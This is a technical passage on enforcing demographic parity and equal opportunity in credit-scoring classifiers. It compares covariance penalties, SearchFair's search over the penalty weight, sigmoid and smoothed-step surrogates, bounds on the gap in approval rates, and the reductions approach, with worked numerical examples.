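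The penalty weight must also stay below a limit. A probability score has to lie between 0 and 1, but $S(x)$ falls below 0 if $\lambda$ is large and the applicants with features $x$ are mostly in group A and unlikely to repay. Suppose $\eta = 0.02$, $\bar\eta = 0.9$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Each unit by which the bank lowers these applicants' log-odds reduces the penalty term by $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, but it raises the average loss by at most 0.02. Lowering the score always pays, so the objective has no minimum. For a solution to exist everywhere, $\lambda$ has to be below

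$$\lambda_{\max} = \min\left\{\inf_{\bar\eta(x)>\pi}\frac{\eta(x)}{\bar\eta(x)-\pi},\;\; \inf_{\bar\eta(x)<\pi}\frac{1-\eta(x)}{\pi-\bar\eta(x)}\right\}$$

The limit is 0.05 for the applicants in the example, but Song and colleagues point out that it depends on the data and that no positive value is safe for every dataset. If some applicants from group A's typical background are practically certain to default, the limit is close to zero. This is another form of the earlier problem of extreme scores. The exponential loss avoids it because that loss grows fast enough to outweigh a linear penalty of any size.

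Exceeding the limit need not make any decisions wrong, because the applicants whose scores tend to minus infinity have $S(x)<0$ and the most accurate classifier would refuse them too. In practice, though, a model with a limited number of weights cannot lower those scores without changing others, which makes some of the other decisions wrong.

### A simulation and a credit study

Song and colleagues' simulation has two features and two equally common labels. The features are normally distributed around a different centre for each label. They are restricted to a square because the limit on $\lambda$ would be zero if they were unbounded. Group membership depends on both features, and group A makes up 51% of the population. With this setup, the limit on $\lambda$ is 1.18.

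They trained the penalised logistic model on 20,000 points, 20 times for each setting, and measured how far its decisions were from the best combination of error and gap at $\lambda = 0.6$. The shortfall was smallest when the training weight was also 0.6, stayed small for other weights up to the limit, and rose steeply beyond it. The researchers knew $\eta$ and $\bar\eta$ because they had generated the data, and the model's score was a weighted sum of the two. Such a sum can reproduce the best decision boundary exactly, so the simulation tests the theory under favourable conditions.

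The second test uses 150,000 real credit records from a public competition. The task is to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as 6.7% did. The two groups are people under 25, who are 1.4% of the data, and everyone else. The model uses age in the training penalty but not in its predictions. Missing a future delinquent counts four times as much as a false alarm.

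The study uses equal opportunity as its fairness rule, with delinquency as the positive label. It therefore equalises the rate at which the model detects future delinquents in the two age groups, not the chance that someone who would repay gets a loan.

| Model | Penalty weight λ | Gap in detection rates, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9 | 0.15 |
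| Support vector machine | 2 | 48.9 |
| Logistic regression | about 0.4 | 0.5 |

For the support vector machine, the cost-weighted error was 0.0401 without a penalty and 0.0399 at $\lambda = 0.9$, so closing the gap did not measurably increase the error. The model was not very good to begin with, since it missed 64% of future delinquents. Above $\lambda = 1.1$, the error and the gap both rose. Song and colleagues explain that the hinge loss can offset the penalty only up to a fixed level, after which the scores drift in the direction that lowers the penalty.

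The gap of 0.15 points is less precise than it looks. The proportions in the paper imply only about 217 future delinquents under 25, so chance alone gives their detection rate a standard error of about 3 points. Song and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ from the same predictions on which they report the gap, which makes it look smaller than it would on new borrowers. Neither effect is large enough to explain the fall from 12.7 points, but the remaining gap could well be a few points in either direction.

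The two models needed quite different weights to close the gap in decisions. In theory, two correctly matched losses give the same decisions at the same $\lambda$, so real models probably differ from the unrestricted functions in the theorem. A developer therefore can't calculate the right weight in advance or take it from another model. Song and colleagues found their weights by trying a range of values and measuring the gap at each one.

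### The right family and the wrong member

The mean-score constraint sets the weight differently. As explained earlier, it is equivalent to a penalty with the weight $\lambda$ that brings the groups' mean scores within the tolerance. By Song and colleagues' formula, an unrestricted logistic model trained this way belongs to the right family of classifiers, but the $\lambda$ that equalises mean scores need not equalise approvals. This consequence and the two examples below are derived from the formula and are not results from their paper.

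Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant:

| Type | η | η̄ | Probability score at λ = 0 | Probability score at λ = 1.275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The average of $\bar\eta$ is 0.5, so the groups are equally large. Group A consists of the four types in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and group B has the same proportions in reverse. The mean-score gap in log-odds is therefore

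$$G = 0.3\,(f_1 - f_4) + 0.1\,(f_2 - f_3)$$

where $f_k$ is the log-odds of type $k$. Without a penalty, $G$ is 1.38. At $\lambda = 1.275$ the four log-odds are 0.070, −0.110, 0.313 and −0.070, and $G$ is zero to three decimal places. Both groups then have a mean score of about 0.05. The limit on $\lambda$ is 3, so the problem has a proper solution.

The decisions change only when one of the types crosses a probability score of 0.5:

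| λ | Types approved | Approved in A | Approved in B | Decision gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1, 2 | 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.7375 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 90% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.7125 |
| 1 to 4/3 | 1, 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6625 |
| 4/3 to 3 | 3, 4 | 30% | 70% | −0.4 | 0.2625 |

A bank that requires exactly equal mean scores gets the classifier in the third row. Its decision gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and its accuracy from 0.7375 to 0.6625. No other classifier with a decision gap of 0.2 is more accurate. But half of the original decision gap remains, even though the bank's own fairness measure, the difference in mean scores, is zero.

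No row of the table has a gap of zero. At $\lambda = 4/3$ exactly, types 1 and 4 both have a probability score of 0.5, and approving or refusing them does not change the penalised objective. The bank can therefore reach parity by always approving type 3, approving type 1 a third of the time, and never approving the others. Both groups then have an approval rate of one third, and accuracy is about 0.529. Approving everyone would also give parity, with an accuracy of 0.5125. Parity lowers accuracy this much because the types most likely to repay are also the most common in group A.

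Equalising mean scores can also create a gap in approval rates where there was none. If the four types instead have $\eta$ of 0.95, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45, and $\bar\eta$ of 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3, the bank approves the first two types without a penalty, and both groups have an approval rate of 50%. A bank that set $\lambda$ by the gap in approval rates would therefore leave it at zero. But group A has the higher mean score, because the first type's log-odds are so high, and equalising the means takes a $\lambda$ of about 0.46. That raises the fourth type from 0.45 to 0.54, so the bank approves it as well. Approval rates become 65% in group A and 85% in group B, and accuracy falls from 0.675 to 0.65.

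### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, keeps the convex penalty but chooses its weight by the decision gap. For each weight it trains a model by minimising

$$\hat L(f) + \lambda\,R(f) + \beta\,\Omega(f)$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss, $R$ is a convex stand-in for the signed decision gap, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The search then has four steps:

1. Train one model with a small weight and one with a large weight, and calculate each model's decision gap by counting approvals. The gaps must have opposite signs, so that one model favours group A and the other favours group B. Weights of 0 and 1 usually achieve this. If they don't, the developer has to try other weights or another penalty.
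2. Train a third model with the weight halfway between the two, and calculate its decision gap.
3. If that gap is positive, let the new weight replace the one that had a positive gap. Otherwise, let it replace the other one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return whichever of the two remaining models has the smaller gap.

Lohaus and colleagues use ten rounds, which narrow the interval from a width of 1 to about 0.001 and require training twelve models in all. Training each model is a convex problem. The non-convex part of the task is now a search over a single number, which is practical for the bank even if the model has hundreds of weights.

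The penalty must use the signed covariance, so that the bank can push group A's mean score below group B's if equalising approvals requires it. If the bank penalised the absolute value of the covariance in the four-type example, raising the weight above 1.275 would have no effect, because the mean scores would already be equal.

The experiments use hinge-loss bounds on the decision gap, taken from Wu, Zhang and Wu, as $R$. Lohaus and colleagues stress that any convex approximation will work if it yields two gaps of opposite sign. The mean-score gap can therefore also serve as $R$, as long as the features and weights are bounded.

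### Why the search can find a zero

The search relies on a theorem that the decision gap changes continuously with $\lambda$. So if the gap is positive at one weight and negative at another, it must be zero at some weight in between.

The reasoning starts with the model. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the best models for the weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$. The theorem requires the objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, and a squared penalty on the weights ensures this. Each model then beats the other on its own objective by at least $\frac{m}{2}\|f-f'\|^2$, where $m$ measures the curvature. If $R$ always lies between $-B$ and $B$, adding the two inequalities gives

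$$\|f-f'\|^2 \le \frac{2B}{m}\,|\lambda-\lambda'|$$

A small change in the weight therefore produces a small change in the model, and hence in every applicant's score, so only applicants very close to the threshold can get a different decision. If practically nobody has a score of exactly 0, the threshold, the share of such applicants falls to zero as the change in $\lambda$ shrinks, and the approval rates change continuously. Lohaus and colleagues plotted the gap for models trained on 1,000 people from census data. At each fixed complexity penalty, the results moved smoothly from a gap in favour of one group to a gap in favour of the other as $\lambda$ varied.

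The four-type example violates the condition about scores of exactly 0. At $\lambda = 4/3$, types 1 and 4, which together make up half of each group, are exactly on the threshold. They all change sides at once, so the gap jumps from 0.2 to −0.4 without passing through zero. If the bank starts the search with weights of 0 and 2.5, the midpoints are 1.25, 1.875, 1.5625 and so on, closing in on 4/3 from both sides. The search ends with one model on each side and returns the one with the gap of 0.2.

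These are the same decisions that the mean-score constraint produced, but the bank now knows that the gap is 0.2. It also has both models it needs for exact parity. If it uses the model with a gap of 0.2 for a random two thirds of applicants and the model with a gap of $-0.4$ for the rest, the expected gap is $\frac23(0.2) - \frac13(0.4) = 0$, and the accuracy is the 0.529 found above.

Real applicants rarely fall into four types. If the chances of repayment varied even slightly within each type, the gap would fall steeply around 4/3 but pass through zero. Large jumps are a danger mainly when a model uses a few categorical features, so that many applicants have identical scores.

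### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not limit the loss of accuracy. The gap may be zero at several weights, and the search may not find the one that gives the most accurate model. Zeng and colleagues' proof that the gap never rises with $\lambda$ applies to the ideal classifiers, not to a restricted model trained on a sample. The model with a zero gap may also be almost useless, if it approves nearly everyone or nearly no one.

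Lohaus and colleagues address accuracy in a separate theorem about models that score people by their similarity to reference cases. If the average similarities predict the labels well, give clearly positive scores equally often in both groups, and leave few people near the boundary, then with enough reference cases a classifier that is both fair and accurate very probably exists. The bound on its decision gap includes a factor of one over the smaller group's share of the population, which is 10 if that share is a tenth. The theorem does not guarantee that SearchFair will find this classifier.

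The other open question is whether the gap stays small on new data. The continuity theorem concerns the gap in the whole population, but the bank can only count approvals in a sample. SearchFair uses the sample's gap instead, so Lohaus and colleagues describe the fairness of the result as guaranteed up to sampling errors. With 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the gap in a fresh sample has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, even if the population's gap is zero. The gap on new data can be larger with a flexible model, because the search tunes $\lambda$ on decisions about the same people the model was fitted to. SearchFair nevertheless kept the gaps on test data close to zero on six real datasets. A bank can reduce the risk by counting approvals among applicants it left out of training, though it then needs another set of applicants to check the final model.

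## Closer substitutes for the threshold

SearchFair keeps a rough convex penalty and corrects for its errors by counting decisions. Another approach replaces the raw score with a function that behaves more like the threshold, so that the surrogate gap is close to the gap in approval rates. The bank usually has to give up convexity to do this. The table applies the main surrogates to the ten applicants used earlier, whose decision gap is 0.2.

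| Surrogate | $g(f)$ | Range | Surrogate gap | Convex for a linear model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | $f$ | unlimited | 0.78 | Yes |
| One-sided score | $\min(0, f)$ | up to 0 | 0.26 | No |
| Hinge pair | $\max(0, 1+f)$ and $\min(1, f)$ | unlimited | bounds of −0.56 and 1.80 | Yes |
| Ramp | $\min(\max(0, f+\frac12), 1)$ | 0 to 1 | 0.28 | No |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ | 0 to 1 | 0.16 | No |
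| Hyperbolic tangent | $\tanh(f)$ | −1 to 1 | 0.44 | No |
| Scaled sigmoid | $\sigma(10f)$ | 0 to 1 | 0.23 | No |
| Scaled smoothed step | $\phi_\mu(10f)$, defined below | about 0 to 1 | 0.20 | No |

### Counting only scores below the threshold

According to Lohaus and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues replaced the score with $\min(0, f)$ in a second paper on fair classification. For equal opportunity, an approved repayer then counts as 0 and a refused one counts as their score, which is negative. Very high scores therefore no longer affect the constraint, but very low scores still do. If each group has ten repayers, one refusal at −3 in group A balances three refusals at −1 in group B, although 90% of repayers are approved in group A and 70% in group B.

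For a linear model, $\min(0, f)$ is a concave function of the weights. The constraint contains the difference between two such averages, which is neither convex nor concave. The convex-concave procedure deals with this in four steps:

1. Start from some set of weights and note which applicants the model currently refuses.
2. In the group whose average has the wrong curvature, count the full score of everyone currently refused and 0 for everyone currently approved. This replaces the average with its tangent and makes the constraint convex.
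3. Solve the convex problem to get new weights.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

A concave function lies below its tangent, so each solution also satisfies the original constraint. But the result depends on the starting weights and may be only a local optimum. Lohaus and colleagues found that, on their artificial data, this surrogate is closer to the decision gap than the raw score is, but still quite far from it.

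### A convex bound on each side

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, keep the problem convex by using two surrogates, one for each direction of unfairness. (SearchFair's hinge bounds come from the same three researchers.) They first write the decision gap as group A's approval rate plus group B's refusal rate, minus 1. They then replace the indicators with a convex function that is never smaller, or with a concave one that is never larger. With hinge functions, the two bounds are

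$$\overline D(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A}\max(0, 1+f(x_i)) + \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B}\max(0, 1-f(x_i)) - 1$$

$$\underline D(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A}\min(1, f(x_i)) + \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B}\min(1, -f(x_i)) - 1$$

The decision gap always lies between them, and the constraints $\overline D(f) \le c_1$ and $-\underline D(f) \le c_2$ are both convex.

However, the bounds are too far apart to be useful together. An applicant with score $f$ contributes $\max(1, |f|)$ more to the upper bound than to the lower one. This difference is at least 1, so $\overline D - \underline D$ is at least 2 for every classifier. A classifier can therefore satisfy both constraints only if $c_1 + c_2 \ge 2$, but a decision gap never exceeds 1.

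Zhang and colleagues adjust the limits to allow for the looseness of the surrogates. The adjustment uses $R$, the largest decision gap that any classifier could have on the data. A classifier reaches $R$ by approving exactly those applicants whose features are more typical of group A than of group B. To guarantee a decision gap between $-c_2$ and $c_1$, the adjusted limits for the hinge pair work out at $c_1 + 1 - R$ and $c_2 + 1 - R$. Since the two limits must still add up to at least 2, the bank needs $c_1 + c_2 \ge 2R$. If it wants the same tolerance in both directions, that tolerance has to be at least $R$, and every classifier already meets it. (This consequence follows from the formulas but is not in the paper.)

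Lohaus and colleagues had the same problem with linear classifiers on their artificial data. The constraints had no solution when both tolerances were 1.13 or less, or when one was 0 and the other 1.95 or less.

In experiments on American and Dutch census data, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless achieved smaller decision gaps than either of Zafar and colleagues' methods did. On the American data $R$ was 0.967, so their bounds could have guaranteed a small gap in at most one direction. $R$ is more useful as a check before training, because the bank needs no fairness constraint if $R$ is below its tolerance. Zhang and colleagues created a version of the census data with $R = 0.046$, and four standard classifiers trained on it had gaps of at most 0.001.

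### Curves that level off

The remaining surrogates level off on both sides of the threshold, so an applicant far above it counts as roughly one approval. The simplest is the ramp, which rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of −0.5 to 1 at 0.5. Its slope is exactly zero outside that range.

The sigmoid has a positive slope everywhere, but for scores near 0 it is almost a straight line, $\frac12 + f/4$. If a model gives all applicants scores close to the threshold, constraining the average sigmoid is therefore practically the same as constraining the mean score. The hyperbolic tangent, which Padh and colleagues chose, is a rescaled sigmoid, since $\tanh(f) = 2\sigma(2f) - 1$. Its gap is twice that of $\sigma(2f)$, so an equivalent tolerance has to be twice as large.

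Yao and colleagues make the curve steeper by using $\sigma(wf)$ with a scale $w$. Khatti and colleagues start from the ramp instead and round off its two corners. They use the approximation $\max(t, 0) \approx \frac12\big(t + \sqrt{t^2+\mu}\big)$ twice, with a small $\mu$:

$$u(t) = \tfrac12\Big(t + \tfrac12 + \sqrt{(t+\tfrac12)^2 + \mu}\Big), \qquad \phi_\mu(t) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(1 - u(t) + \sqrt{(1-u(t))^2 + \mu}\Big)$$

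They call this the smoothed step and also scale it, by replacing $t$ with a multiple of $t$.

A steeper curve follows the decisions better, but it gives the optimiser less information about applicants away from the threshold. The next table shows this for the ten applicants. The slopes are those of the surrogate for two refused members of group B:

| Scale $w$ of the sigmoid | Surrogate gap | Slope at a score of −0.4 | Slope at a score of −1.5 |
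|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.18 | 0.000003 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.0000001 | practically 0 |

At a scale of 50, the surrogate gap equals the decision gap to three decimals. But neither applicant now noticeably affects the direction of the next training step, so the surrogate has the same defect as the indicator. The surrogate gap doesn't approach 0.2 steadily, because at intermediate scales some applicants count almost fully while others near the threshold still count partly.

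Yao and colleagues warn that a very large scale makes training harder because the gradient shrinks. Khatti and colleagues used a scale of 50 and found no such difficulty. This may be partly because their models output probability scores. Near the threshold, a probability changes a quarter as fast as the log-odds, so a scale of 50 applied to probabilities is equivalent to about 12.5 applied to log-odds.

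The smoothed step also flattens more slowly than the sigmoid. With a scale of 50 and $\mu = 0.01$, its slope at a score of 1 is about 0.00005, compared with $10^{-20}$ for the sigmoid.

### Penalties without a minimum

Surrogates that don't level off also leave the training objective without a minimum above a certain penalty weight, as already described for the covariance penalty. Bendekgey and Sudderth derive this limit for models that end in a weighted sum of features, which can be the raw data or the output of a neural network's earlier layers. They add $\lambda$ times the signed surrogate gap to the logistic loss, where group A is the group the unconstrained model favours.

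Take a feature that is never negative and has a higher mean in group A than in group B, and suppose training lowers its weight without limit. The scores of everyone with the feature fall, which raises the loss for repayers among them but lowers the surrogate average more in group A than in group B. Let $q$ be the average, over all applicants, of the feature's value for repayers and 0 for defaulters. The loss eventually rises by $q$ for each unit by which the weight falls. The penalty falls by $\lambda\,\delta\,(\bar x_A - \bar x_B)$, where $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$ are the feature's group means and $\delta$ is the surrogate's slope at very low scores. The objective therefore has no minimum if

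$$\lambda > \lambda^* = \frac{q}{\delta\,(\bar x_A - \bar x_B)}$$

For example, suppose 6% of group A and 2% of group B have a certain job, and 1% of all applicants have the job and would repay. With the raw score as surrogate, $\delta = 1$ and $\lambda^* = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25$. A similar condition holds for features more common in group B, except that the weight rises. The lowest $\lambda^*$ among all features is the limit for the whole model.

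On the census income data, one occupation category, protective services, set the limit at about 0.066. Beyond it, the predicted probabilities became very poor, but accuracy barely changed because only 4% of people were in that category.

The problem is worse with a neural network because it learns its own features. It can construct a feature that is common in group A and rare among people with positive labels, which pushes $\lambda^*$ towards zero. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a deep network to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, the raw-score penalty failed almost immediately, and the mean log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates. The problem was milder in networks that started from pre-trained weights.

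This also limits SearchFair, which needs one penalty weight that favours group A and another that favours group B. With a surrogate that fails in this way, the second weight may not exist.

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three replacements:

- The log-sigmoid difference uses $\ln(1+e^f)$ for people with negative labels and $-\ln(1+e^{-f})$ for those with positive labels. Adding it to the logistic loss just changes the weight of each training example. With equally large groups and $\lambda = 0.1$, group A's defaulters and group B's repayers have a weight of 1.2, and everyone else has 0.8. Training a linear model stays convex as long as no weight is negative, which means that $\lambda$ can't exceed the smaller group's share of the data.
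- The log-sigmoid sum is a smooth version of Zhang and colleagues' upper bound, with $\ln(1+e^f)/\ln 2$ in place of the hinge. The lower bound is unnecessary because the developer already knows which group the unconstrained model favours. This penalty is convex and can never fall without limit.
- The plain sigmoid also avoids the problem, because its slope is zero at both extremes. It makes training non-convex even for a linear model, and in deep networks its small gradients may cause further difficulty.

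The log-sigmoid sum passed the outlier test described earlier, since the added point left its decision boundary and its accuracy of 0.74 unchanged.

Bendekgey and Sudderth also compared the surrogates on income and reoffending data, two sets of face photographs, and Yelp reviews, where the network predicted whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. They rate the log-sigmoid difference best in practice, although its guarantees are weaker. It never failed, even at weights where the theory allows failure. The log-sigmoid sum gave poorer probabilities, which they attribute to its penalty on confident scores. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the image and text data, perhaps because of additional local optima. They used one training and test split for each dataset, so small differences between the surrogates mean little.

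Bendekgey and Sudderth report in their *Supplement* how long the search for a penalty weight took. For the celebrity photographs, testing eight penalties at 21 weights apiece took 240 hours of GPU time. On tabular data, surrogates with corners, such as the hinge, took about ten times as long to converge as smooth ones.

### What a steep surrogate guarantees

A surrogate between 0 and 1 allows the kind of guarantee that the mean-score constraint lacks. Suppose every approved applicant has a surrogate value of at least $1-\gamma$ and every refused applicant has a value of at most $\gamma$. Let $r$ be a group's approval rate and $m$ its average surrogate value. Then

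$$(1-\gamma)\,r \;\le\; m \;\le\; \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,r$$

The lower limit is the case where approved applicants are at $1-\gamma$ and refused ones at 0. The upper limit has them at 1 and $\gamma$. Using the lower limit for group A and the upper limit for group B gives

$$m_A - m_B \ge (1-\gamma)(r_A - r_B) - \gamma$$

The same holds with the groups swapped. If the surrogate gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the decision gap therefore satisfies

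$$|r_A - r_B| \le \frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, approval rates differ by at most 7.4 percentage points.

Khatti and colleagues adapt a theorem by Yao and colleagues and state a slightly lower bound, $\varepsilon + \gamma$, which is not quite right. Suppose everyone in group A has a surrogate value of 0.9 and everyone in group B has 0.1, so $\gamma = 0.1$. The surrogate gap is 0.8 and the stated bound is 0.9, but the bank approves all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 1. The formula above gives $0.9/0.9 = 1$. The mistake is in a step of the proof that moves to a scale from −1 to 1. The interval $[1-\gamma, 1]$ should become $[1-2\gamma, 1]$, but the proof still uses $[1-\gamma, 1]$. Correcting that step gives $\varepsilon + 2\gamma$, which is also valid but never better than the formula above when the bound is below 1. For small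 $\gamma$, the difference hardly matters in practice.

Yao and colleagues' original bound is $\varepsilon/2 + \gamma$. Their proof assumes a surrogate between −1 and 1, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and the bound is correct in that case. However, they state it for the sigmoid, where it fails by a larger margin, giving 0.5 in the same example.

No such guarantee is possible for the raw score, because a few very high scores can close the surrogate gap without changing any decision, as in the earlier example of ten extreme scores.

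### Applicants near the threshold

The guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ grows, and $\gamma$ depends on the applicant closest to the threshold. With the plain sigmoid on log-odds, $\gamma = 0.05$ would require every predicted probability to be above 95% or below 5%. With a scale of 50, the same $\gamma$ requires only that no probability lie between 48.5% and 51.5%. But training does not keep applicants out of that range, so the bank can only check the condition after training.

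Even with a steep surrogate, the surrogate gap can be far smaller than the decision gap when a large group scores just beside the threshold. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 people in group A scored 0.501 and everyone in group B scored 0.499. A sigmoid with a scale of 50, centred on the threshold, maps these scores to 0.512 and 0.488. The surrogate gap is 0.02, while the decision gap is 0.99. The guarantee still holds, but $\gamma$ is 0.488 and the bound is 0.99.

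If only a few applicants are near the threshold, the damage is limited. Yao and colleagues prove that when $k$ applicants violate the condition, the bound rises by

$$\frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

With 1,000 people in each group, 50 exceptions add 5 percentage points. They conclude that a moderate scale is enough because a few exceptions do little harm.

They also conclude that groups of equal size help, because the term is smallest when $n_A = n_B$. This conclusion depends on how they simplified the proof. An intermediate step supports the tighter term $\frac12(k_A/n_A + k_B/n_B)$, where $k_A$ and $k_B$ count the exceptions in each group. This term depends on the share of each group near the threshold, which duplicating members of the smaller group does not change. In their experiments, however, balancing the groups by duplicating or dropping people made decisions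 more equal, though accuracy sometimes fell.

### Applicants far from the threshold

Yao and colleagues also used the standard box-plot rule for outliers to count the people with unusually large margins, who can distort the mean-score constraint. These outliers made up 7.6% of the test data for census income, 5.1% for COMPAS and 0.8% for a bank's marketing campaign, and almost all of them were on the positive side.

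Yao and colleagues then trained linear classifiers with different surrogates as penalties. The table gives the average decision gap on test data, with the standard deviation, and the accuracy in brackets:

| Surrogate | Census income | Bank marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.182 ± 0.018 (83.8%) | 0.192 ± 0.003 (91.0%) | 0.281 ± 0.035 (66.6%) |
| Raw score | 0.060 ± 0.020 (81.0%) | 0.037 ± 0.041 (89.2%) | 0.039 ± 0.022 (63.6%) |
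| Sigmoid | 0.033 ± 0.011 (80.2%) | 0.021 ± 0.044 (88.9%) | 0.034 ± 0.013 (62.9%) |
| Scaled sigmoid | 0.029 ± 0.010 (80.5%) | 0.014 ± 0.031 (88.9%) | 0.030 ± 0.018 (62.7%) |

Using the raw score in place of the threshold already removes most of the gap. Replacing the raw score with a sigmoid clearly helps on the income data, where outliers are most common, but on the other two datasets the improvement is small compared with the variation between runs. Scaling the sigmoid also brings only a small improvement relative to that variation, on all three datasets. The scaled version had one more setting to tune, because Yao and colleagues chose the scale from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on a validation set.

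They also tried a correction that works with any surrogate. Between rounds of training, it multiplies group B's surrogate by a factor that makes the surrogate gap equal to the counted decision gap. On the income data, this reduced the raw score's gap from 0.060 to 0.053 but raised the scaled sigmoid's gap from 0.029 to 0.037.

### Requested and achieved ratios

Khatti and colleagues impose the surrogate as a hard constraint instead of a penalty, so the developer can specify a level of fairness directly. As in the four-fifths rule, they constrain a ratio, requiring each group's average surrogate value to be at least $\delta$ times the other's. Their algorithm, sequential quadratic programming, repeatedly solves a small problem with a quadratic objective and linearised constraints.

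Khatti and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and a linear model on the Law School data, with race. They then compared the requested $\delta$ with the ratio of positive decisions that the models achieved. Without scaling, the smoothed step almost reached the requested ratios and the sigmoid fell far short. With a scale of 50, both functions closely matched the requested ratios. At a requested ratio of 0.8, the ratio of counted decisions met the limit on both datasets. These results are for the training data, but they report similar results on test data.

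If the threshold is 0.5, as is usual, the unscaled sigmoid fails because its values vary too little. The models output probability scores, so the distance to the threshold is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the sigmoid of that distance is between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of two group averages is then at least 0.61 whatever the decisions are, so requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 has no effect. Over the same range, the smoothed step is nearly a straight line and returns roughly the probability score. Its unscaled version therefore equalises mean probability scores, which happened to work well on these data.

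A tolerance on the covariance can also produce a given ratio, but the developer has to find the right value by trial and error. Khatti and colleagues see avoiding this search as the main practical advantage of the tighter surrogates. They also found penalties hard to tune. On the Law School data, a heavier penalty did not always make the decisions fairer.

Requesting a ratio is less reliable when few people are approved. By the same reasoning as above, group B's approval rate can be up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ below $\delta$ times group A's. If the bank requests a ratio of 0.8, approves 10% of group A and has $\gamma = 0.01$, group B's rate could be as low as 7%, a ratio of 0.7.

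The Law School data are also an easy test. At a requested ratio of 0.8, the model was 90.1% accurate, but 89.1% of people in the data have a positive label, so a model that approves everyone would be almost as accurate and have a ratio of 1. The Adult data are harder because the ratio in the true labels is only 0.36. Accuracy on these data was 81.4% at a requested ratio of 0.8 and 80.8% at 0.9, compared with 75.6% for a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

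On a laptop, one training run on the Adult data took an average of 149 minutes with the covariance constraint, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. With the linear model on the Law School data, all three took about 11 minutes.

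## Constraining the decisions themselves

The methods described so far replace the threshold in the training objective with a smoother function. A bank can instead constrain the actual count of approvals and change how it solves the problem. It can turn the fairness rule into weights on the training examples, use a surrogate only where it needs a gradient, give the exact problem to an integer-programming solver, or train without any constraint and adjust the thresholds afterwards.

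### A price on unequal approvals

*Fair Regression*, described above, extends an earlier method for yes-or-no decisions. In that method, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, let the bank use a lottery over classifiers. For each applicant, the bank draws a classifier from a distribution $Q$ and follows its decision. Write $r_g(Q)$ for group $g$'s expected approval rate and $r(Q)$ for the rate among all applicants. The problem is

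$$\min_Q\; \mathrm{err}(Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |r_g(Q) - r(Q)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every group } g$$

A lottery's error and approval rates are averages over its classifiers, weighted by their probabilities, so the problem is linear in those probabilities and the set of allowed lotteries is convex. There is one probability for every possible classifier, which is far too many to list, so the method builds the lottery one classifier at a time. The bank supplies labelled data with group membership, a learning algorithm, the tolerance $\varepsilon$, a cap $B$ on the sum of the Lagrange multipliers for the fairness constraints, and a precision $\nu$.

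1. Put a price on each way of breaking the rule, such as too many approvals in group A.
2. Convert the prices into costs of approving or refusing each past applicant, and train a classifier to minimise the total cost.
3. Count that classifier's approvals. Raise the prices of the constraints it violates and lower the others.
4. Repeat until neither a different classifier nor different prices would improve on the averages so far by more than $\nu$. Return a lottery in which every classifier trained along the way is equally likely.

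This is a zero-sum game between a learner and an opponent who sets the prices, and the average play of the two approaches an equilibrium. The costs in step 2 are simple for demographic parity with two groups. Every wrong decision costs 1, approving a member of group A costs an extra $\delta$, and approving a member of an equally large group B costs $\delta$ less. With $\delta = 0.4$:

| Past applicant | Cost of approval | Cost of refusal | Training label | Weight |
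|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer in A | 0.4 | 1 | approve | 0.6 |
| Defaulter in A | 1.4 | 0 | refuse | 1.4 |
| Repayer in B | −0.4 | 1 | approve | 1.4 |
| Defaulter in B | 0.6 | 0 | refuse | 0.6 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. The log-sigmoid difference produces weights of the same form, but here the bank adjusts them by counting approvals. If $\delta$ rises above 1, repayers in A get the label "refuse", which keeps the weights from becoming negative.

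Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can do the training, and it doesn't need the fairness rule or anyone's group as input. The method is available in Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardised descriptions of fairness methods, Fairlearn's version works with any model that has the usual fit and predict functions.

The four-type example shows why the method returns a lottery. With exact training and zero tolerance, the penalty weight would stay close to the value at which the decision gap jumps from 0.2 to −0.4, and the learner would alternate between the classifiers with those two gaps. The lottery would approach the mixture of the two that gives parity, whereas SearchFair would return only one of them.

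### How strong the reductions guarantee is

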